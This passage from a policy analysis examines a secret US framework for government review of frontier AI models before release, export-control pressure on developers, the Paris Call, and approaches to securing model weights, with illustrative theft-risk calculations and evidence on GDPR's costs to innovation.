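The administration answers in the order itself, which calls the framework voluntary and rules out using it to create a licensing requirement. OpenAI also described its limits as voluntary, in contrast to the binding order against Anthropic (Fortune, 2026). Developers sometimes hold back a dangerous model without being asked, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview in April, so some of their cooperation may reflect a shared worry about hacking. Both of Conner's main examples date from before August, so they are evidence of the pressure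 on developers but not of how officials have used the finished framework.

Just Security argues that a mandatory permit system would need authorization by statute and that the courts would quickly block one that lacked it. This protects developers less than it seems to, because officials can already stop a release with export controls, which a statute does authorize. A developer could challenge such an order, but the restrictions on Anthropic lasted only 18 days, and a court might not rule that fast.

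A simple calculation shows why a developer might submit to a review that it dislikes. Suppose the review would delay a release by d days. If the developer refuses, there is a probability p that the government takes the model off the market for D days. If every lost day costs the same and submitting removes the risk, the developer should submit when

d < p × D

The review might add only five days, because the developer can run its own final tests at the same time. If refusing could lead to an 18-day order like the one against Anthropic, submitting would make sense once the developer put the chance of an order above 28 percent. If the order might last 90 days, a 6 percent chance would be enough. The threat is strong mainly because a developer can't know how long an order would last. If the review added the full 30 days, the developer would lose less time to an 18-day order, even if one were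 certain, so officials who want cooperation have good reason to work quickly.

Other pressures seem weaker. Losing federal contracts would cost the largest developers a small share of their revenue, and Anthropic accepted that risk in its dispute with the Pentagon. Public opinion may matter more, because a company would face heavy criticism if it refused a review and its model then helped someone attack a hospital. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) cites a source who said the framework relies on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces". The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) asked whether officials might use their control over the timetable to win concessions from developers.

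For the few companies with the most capable closed models, the arrangement works much like a licence, as long as they believe the government might use export controls again. It is worse for them in one respect, because unlike applicants for a normal licence, they cannot read the requirements or appeal against a refusal.

Conner accepts that a government may sometimes have to restrict a dangerous model, and that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate. He wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions but require disclosure and court review, as some pending bills would.

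### What secrecy costs

Outsiders can't tell whether the government's tests are excellent or superficial. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that people shouldn't have to accept the outputs of AI on "institutional faith" and calls for verifiable evidence, and the same complaint applies to the government's assessments. HIPAA's auditors checked mostly paperwork for years, and the public knows this because an inspector general could compare their work with a published rule.

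Secrecy also makes unequal treatment hard to detect or prove. GPT-5.6 spent 13 days in limited release, and the restrictions on Anthropic's models lasted 18 days. The difference may reflect how dangerous the models were or how well each company gets on with the administration. Conner imagines officials giving one political party early access to a new model before an election, or holding back a rival of a company in which the president's family has invested, though he offers no evidence that either has happened.

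Small developers have a more immediate problem, because a developer that hasn't read the framework can't easily decide whether to take part. The meeting on 4 August included some smaller companies, according to Forlini, but *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) cites a Semafor report that officials had generally excluded small and open-source developers from the discussions. In September more than 25 organisations from left and right asked the White House to publish the framework. Many small companies may never build a covered model and so would avoid the obstacle of a review, but they could still lose business if customers come to prefer models that the government has examined.

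The exclusion of open models is harder to defend. The framework reportedly states that it places no restrictions on them after release, which makes sense because developers cannot recall a model that anyone can download. For the same reason, testing before release would be most valuable for open models. Mitchell (2026) reports in *SCOOP* that officials told companies they were considering adding open models. Chinese developers would probably not participate either way.

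### The case for secrecy and speed

Some of this secrecy is necessary. If the government published its hacking tests, a developer could train a model to do well or badly on them, whichever suited it. Foreign intelligence services would learn which attacks the NSA worries about most and which ones its tests miss. Developers may also be more willing to hand over a model with weakened safeguards if they know the results will stay private.

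These reasons apply much more to the tests and their results than to the procedure. The order classifies the tests but not the framework. When asked about this, the White House official told Axios that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone", which is a weak reason for withholding the framework. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, for instance, publishes its security rules but keeps secret the number of attackers that plants must be able to defend against. The White House could likewise publish who is eligible, how long a review takes, how officials choose trusted partners and how a developer can object, without revealing the test questions.

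Speed is a better argument for the administration's approach. Officials finished the framework in 60 days, whereas the health department's stricter security rule is still a proposal almost two years after it was published. Long reviews would also shorten American developers' lead. If that lead were six months, a 90-day review would use up half of it and a 30-day review a sixth. Delay can also hurt defenders, who need the new model to find their own weaknesses before attackers do. But speed does not justify keeping the finished text secret, since publishing it would not slow any review.

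### The Paris Call

On 9 November 2026, six countries and ten companies signed another voluntary agreement, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed it, but the United States, China, Google and Meta did not, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026).

The signers promise outside testing "where appropriate" but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. A company could therefore test a model after releasing it, or decide that testing wasn't appropriate, without clearly breaking its promise. The White House's review is firmer because it has a time limit and a named official decides which models it covers. Google and Meta also attended the White House meeting in August.

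The Paris Call may be more useful on theft, because its members promise to share alerts about serious incidents. If they treat stolen weights as a serious incident, they should warn each other of a theft. Executive Order 14409 sets up a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities but doesn't ask developers to report stolen models.

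## How the four approaches compare on security, coverage and cost

Agreements such as the Paris Call have no effect on developers that don't sign them. Authorization for federal use and industry certification share this weakness, because developers can opt out of both. Mitch and colleagues considered this weakness, along with security and cost, when they rated the four approaches.

| Approach | Security achieved | Likely compliance | Burden on industry |
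|---|---|---|---|
| Federal regulation | High | High | Heavy |
| Authorization for federal use | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Industry certification | Medium-low | Medium-low | Light |
| Voluntary cooperation | Low | Low | Light |

These ratings are the researchers' judgements and not measured results, so nobody can tell from them how much safer "medium" is than "low".

### Where the ratings and the designs disagree

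Federal regulation ranks highest on security, even though SAFE-AI, the regulatory plan, aims only at SL3 and SL4. SecureAI, the plan for federal purchasing, ranges from SL1 to SL5 depending on the data a model handles. The ranking makes sense if "security achieved" describes the whole industry, because federal regulation would then rank first for its coverage rather than its strictness. SAFE-AI would hold every developer of a powerful model to at least SL3, whereas SecureAI would protect a few models very well and leave many others uncovered.

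The ratings for industry certification also conflict. The study's summary rates the burden on industry as light because developers would shape the requirements. A more detailed comparison later in the study rates it as moderate, the same as for federal purchasing. If moderate is right, a consortium is no less burdensome than federal purchasing, and the case for it depends on developers' expertise and their willingness to follow rules they helped write.

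Both ratings of burden also depend on how many firms take part. The researchers count developers' freedom to stay out in favour of the voluntary regimes, but by that logic a regime that nobody joined would be the cheapest. Comparing the cost to each participating developer would be fairer. SecureAI's top level might then be the most expensive, because no developer can yet meet SL5.

### Why coverage matters

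Some invented numbers show how much one missing developer can matter. Suppose five developers have equally capable models, and a strict rule holds the yearly chance of theft at each to 2 percent. If p₁ to p₅ are the five chances, the chance of at least one theft in a year is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)(1 − p₄)(1 − p₅)

| Rule | Chance of theft at each developer | Chance of at least one theft |
|---|---|---|
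| Strict, covers all five | 2% | 9.6% |
| Strict, one developer stays out | 2% at four, 20% at the fifth | 26.2% |
| Weaker, covers all five | 4% | 18.5% |

The weaker rule covers all five developers and leaves a lower overall chance of a theft than the strict rule that misses one, although it doubles the risk at the other four. Under the strict rule, the uncovered developer alone would leave a 20 percent chance of a theft, even if theft from the other four were impossible. A rule covering all five could let the risk at each rise to about 5.9 percent before the overall chance of a theft exceeded the chance under the strict rule.

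The gap is realistic. Safe Superintelligence, which sells nothing, could ignore a purchasing rule, and xAI has not joined the Frontier Model Forum.

The formula assumes the thefts are independent, which they may not be. Developers share cloud providers and software, so one flaw could expose several of them. At the extreme, any thief who could steal from a careful developer could also steal from every less careful one. The chance of at least one theft would then equal the chance of theft at the weakest developer, which is 2, 20 and 4 percent in the three cases. The cases would still rank in the same order, and the missing developer would matter even more.

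Thieves may also switch targets. If the strict rule drove them from the four careful developers to the fifth, the risk might fall to 1 percent at each of the four and rise to 30 percent at the fifth. The chance of at least one theft would then be about 33 percent.

The assumption that all five models are equally harmful matters more. Let h be the harm from a theft at the fifth developer, as a share of the harm from a theft at any of the others. If every theft counts, the expected yearly harm is 0.08 + 0.2h under the strict rule with a gap and 0.16 + 0.04h under the weaker rule for all five. The weaker rule is better only if h is more than one half. A regulator can therefore leave out a developer whose model is far less dangerous than the leaders' models, but not one whose model is nearly as dangerous.

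The argument also doesn't apply to developers that no American rule can reach. If the fifth developer is Chinese and its chance of a theft stays at 20 percent whatever Congress does, American officials can choose only how strict the rule is for the others. The chance of at least one theft is then 26.2 percent under the strict rule and 32.1 percent under the weaker one.

### Which approaches could happen soon

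The ratings describe each approach as if it were already in place. Another RAND study, *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026), took feasibility into account and reached a different ranking. In three rounds in January and February 2025, 24 American experts judged how desirable and how feasible 11 kinds of legal and policy measures were.

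The experts found voluntary safety standards and incentives to find and disclose risks the most promising. Mandatory standards, mandatory audits and government restrictions on who may develop AI came last. They also thought comprehensive federal action was unlikely within five to ten years, and they grew more sceptical about most measures as the rounds went on.

The two studies can both be right. In the example above, suppose a statute would bring the fifth developer under the strict rule and so cut the yearly chance of a theft from 26.2 to 9.6 percent. If the statute has only a 20 percent chance of passing, the expected cut is 3.3 percentage points. A voluntary programme certain to start would match that if it cut the chance of a theft to 22.9 percent. But Congress can pursue a statute while a voluntary programme runs, so a low chance of passing is a poor reason to stop pursuing one.

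The survey is also weaker evidence about security than about AI policy in general. The experts considered cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control, and they might find a rule against model theft more practical than a rule about how models behave. They answered more than a year before the FRONTIER Act and the export controls on Anthropic, which suggest that the federal government has become more willing to intervene. However, the experts rated desirability as well as feasibility, so pessimism about politics may not explain all of their doubts about mandatory rules.

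### What rules cost in innovation

Rules on protecting model weights are too new for anyone to have measured their effect on innovation. The closest well-studied case is the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018. It is mainly a privacy law, but it also requires companies to secure personal data and report breaches. Economists can estimate its effects by comparing European companies with similar American ones.

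For established firms, the cost of regulation seems modest. In *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production*, Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues (2024) used seven years of records from a global cloud company. Two years after the GDPR took effect, European firms had cut their stored data by 26 percent and their computing by 15 percent relative to comparable American firms. The researchers estimate that the law raised the cost of data by 22 percent but total production costs by only 0.1 to 0.6 percent, because data is a small part of what firms spend. The cost of data rose less for larger firms and those that relied more on computing.

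INFORMS's *GDPR Has Dampened Investment in European Tech Ventures, Study Finds* (2021) summarises a study by Jia, Jin and Wagman that compared venture deals before and after the GDPR. Monthly deals in the EU fell by 26 percent relative to the United States, with a larger fall of 30 percent for companies up to three years old. The effect was largest in the first six months, and the data end less than a year after the law took effect, so some of the drop may have been a temporary reaction to uncertainty.

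Foreign investors pulled back too. *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?* (Jin, Leccese and colleagues, 2025) found a relative fall of 19 percent in funding rounds with American investors and no European ones in the European industries most exposed to the law.

The largest effects appear among phone apps. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) studied 4.1 million apps in Google's store and concluded that the law drove out about a third of them. The number of new apps fell by half. Many of the lost apps were probably trivial, but the number of new apps that succeeded also fell by more than 40 percent, according to NBER's *Impacts of the European Union's Data Protection Regulations*. The remaining apps became less intrusive, as the law intended.

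The costs may also take time to appear. *The Impact of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) on Online Usage* (2024) found that smaller websites and leisure websites lost the most traffic, and that the losses grew once regulators began to enforce the law. Low costs in the first year of an AI security law would therefore be weak evidence that later costs will be low.

Some scholars argue that regulation and innovation need not conflict. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites Anu Bradford, a law professor who thinks it too simple to blame the GDPR for Europe's innovation gap. It also describes a regulatory sandbox, where companies test new products under a regulator's supervision. Companies in the sandbox reached the market 40 percent faster than under the standard process, and those that completed their tests attracted 6.6 times more investment than companies outside it. But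 companies that finish are probably stronger to begin with, so the comparison overstates the sandbox's effect.

Only part of this evidence applies to a few very large AI developers. Demirer and colleagues found the smallest cost increases among large firms that spend heavily on computing, as these developers do, but their study excluded multinational companies and did not measure innovation. The studies of apps and venture funding mostly describe small companies whose products depended on personal data. The GDPR restricted what those companies could do with that data, whereas a rule on guarding weights does not restrict what a developer can train or sell. The app and venture funding studies are a better guide to what might happen in SAFE-AI's second tier, which many start-ups could reach.

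None of these studies measures the cost of slower research, which is probably what frontier developers fear most. Suppose a developer with $50 billion in annual revenue expects its next model to take 12 months to build and to add $10 billion a year. If access controls slow the work by 2 percent, the model arrives about a week late and the developer loses roughly $190 million. A 10 percent slowdown would cost about $1 billion, far more than the $285 million in extra security spending in the earlier invented example. Regulators should therefore measure how long researchers wait for approvals, as well as what companies spend on security. Preventing a theft can offset these losses, because the developer keeps its lead for longer and earns more from its research.

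### Ways to limit the burden

Mitch and colleagues found several devices that keep security rules in proportion to a firm's risk and resources.

| Device | Example | Main weakness for frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Tiers | FedRAMP's low, moderate and high levels | The regulator must measure danger correctly |
| Outcome-based standards | The 18 standards for chemical sites | Skilled people must judge every plan |
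| Permitted alternatives | Payment card rules | A firm may argue for a weaker measure |
| Impact assessments | The 2007 cost estimate for chemical sites | Officials may guess badly |
| Help for small firms | Free training for defence contractors | Few frontier developers are small |

Tiered rules save companies the most because they can exempt harmless ones entirely. The other measures only make the rules easier to follow for companies that are still covered.

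Outcome-based standards and rules with permitted alternatives both let a firm choose its own method. An outcome-based standard makes every firm write a plan and defend it. A rule with permitted alternatives sets a default, and only firms that want to use a different method have to justify it. An AI law could use default rules for newcomers without a large security team and outcome-based standards for the leading developers.

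Impact assessments are less reliable than they look. In 2007 officials expected the chemical security rules to cost $9.84 billion over ten years, but CISA's *Retrospective Analysis of the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards* (2020) put the cost at $1.68 billion. Congress had given the officials six months to write the rules, so they relied on experts' guesses and overestimated both the number of sites and the price of the security measures. The real error was probably smaller, partly because the later analysis seems to have left out cybersecurity costs, as Chemical Facility Security News (2020) found by searching the document.

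A backfit rule for AI, like the one for nuclear plants, would depend on cost forecasts, and a forecast of almost six times the actual cost could block a worthwhile security rule. A safer approach would require a regulator to publish developers' actual costs after two years and drop expensive measures that stop few attacks in tests.

Help for small firms matters more for AI developers' suppliers than for the developers. Mitch and colleagues report that many companies with fewer than 50 employees see the rules for defence and classified work as a barrier, and some give up such work. A data-labelling company might likewise give up work for a developer that passed strict rules on to it. Developers could pay for their suppliers' assessments or, more cheaply, stop giving suppliers access to restricted models.

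### Combining the approaches

Three of the four approaches that Mitch and colleagues describe (SAFE-AI, SecureAI and the consortium) would draw on technical standards for AI security that NIST has yet to complete. Pilot projects between developers and government, which are part of the fourth approach, voluntary cooperation, would help develop those standards whichever approach comes next.

A consortium could then certify developers against a single standard, federal agencies could ask for the certificate when they buy a model, and Congress could later make the standard compulsory, as it did with the electricity industry's voluntary rules. Developers would pay for one audit instead of three. This sequence follows the "trust but verify" principle of *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) by adding checks and penalties to promises developers have already made.

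Starting with a modest rule can also save time. In the earlier example, the chance of at least one theft over three years is about 60 percent with one developer outside a strict rule, but would be about 46 percent if a weaker rule covered all five. If officials could introduce a weaker law immediately, waiting three years for a strict universal one would therefore leave a higher risk of theft in the meantime. However, Congress might treat the weaker law as sufficient and not pass a stricter one.

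Cibralic and colleagues argue that governments alone are unlikely to manage AI's risks in time, and that businesses and civil society can partly compensate. Romanosky and colleagues suggest disclosure programmes and legal safe harbours, which protect researchers from being sued for reporting flaws. A developer could offer both without waiting for Congress, by paying for reports of flaws and promising not to sue the people who send them.

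A combination can still fail if each part relies on another part that doesn't work. The Institute for Security and Technology examined a proposal that combines private assessors, liability for severe harm and mandatory testing by CAISI. Under the proposal, CAISI could not block a release, and developers could release a model if testing missed its deadline, so an understaffed CAISI would hardly constrain them. The private assessors would have to build their business from nothing. The institute notes that because there are only about five leading developers, government assessors could be faster and more independent.

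### Choices that are hard to reverse

In *AI Governance at the Frontier*, Narayanan, Ji and colleagues (2025) advise policymakers to examine the assumptions behind competing proposals and keep room to change course. Some early steps are much safer than others by that test, because technical standards, incident reports and test results remain useful under any later regime, and officials can tighten or drop a purchasing rule without a new law.

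Federal preemption is harder to undo. If Congress overrides state laws and its own rules prove weak, states can't try something stronger until Congress acts again. Protection from lawsuits is also hard to undo, because developers and their investors will come to rely on it and fight to keep it. Congress could give both an expiry date, so supporters would have to make the case for renewal.

A government that leaves all testing to private firms may never build the skills to check their work. If it starts with federal examiners, it can still use private assessors later, because experienced examiners can train them or join them.

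Moving from mandatory rules to voluntary help is easier than moving back. Congress could restore the lapsed chemical security law in a day, but CISA would need much longer to rebuild its staff and its records of dangerous sites.

Developers can also close off choices. Once a company or a thief publishes a model's weights, no rule can make them secret again. That is a reason to put basic protections in place before officials decide which approach is best.
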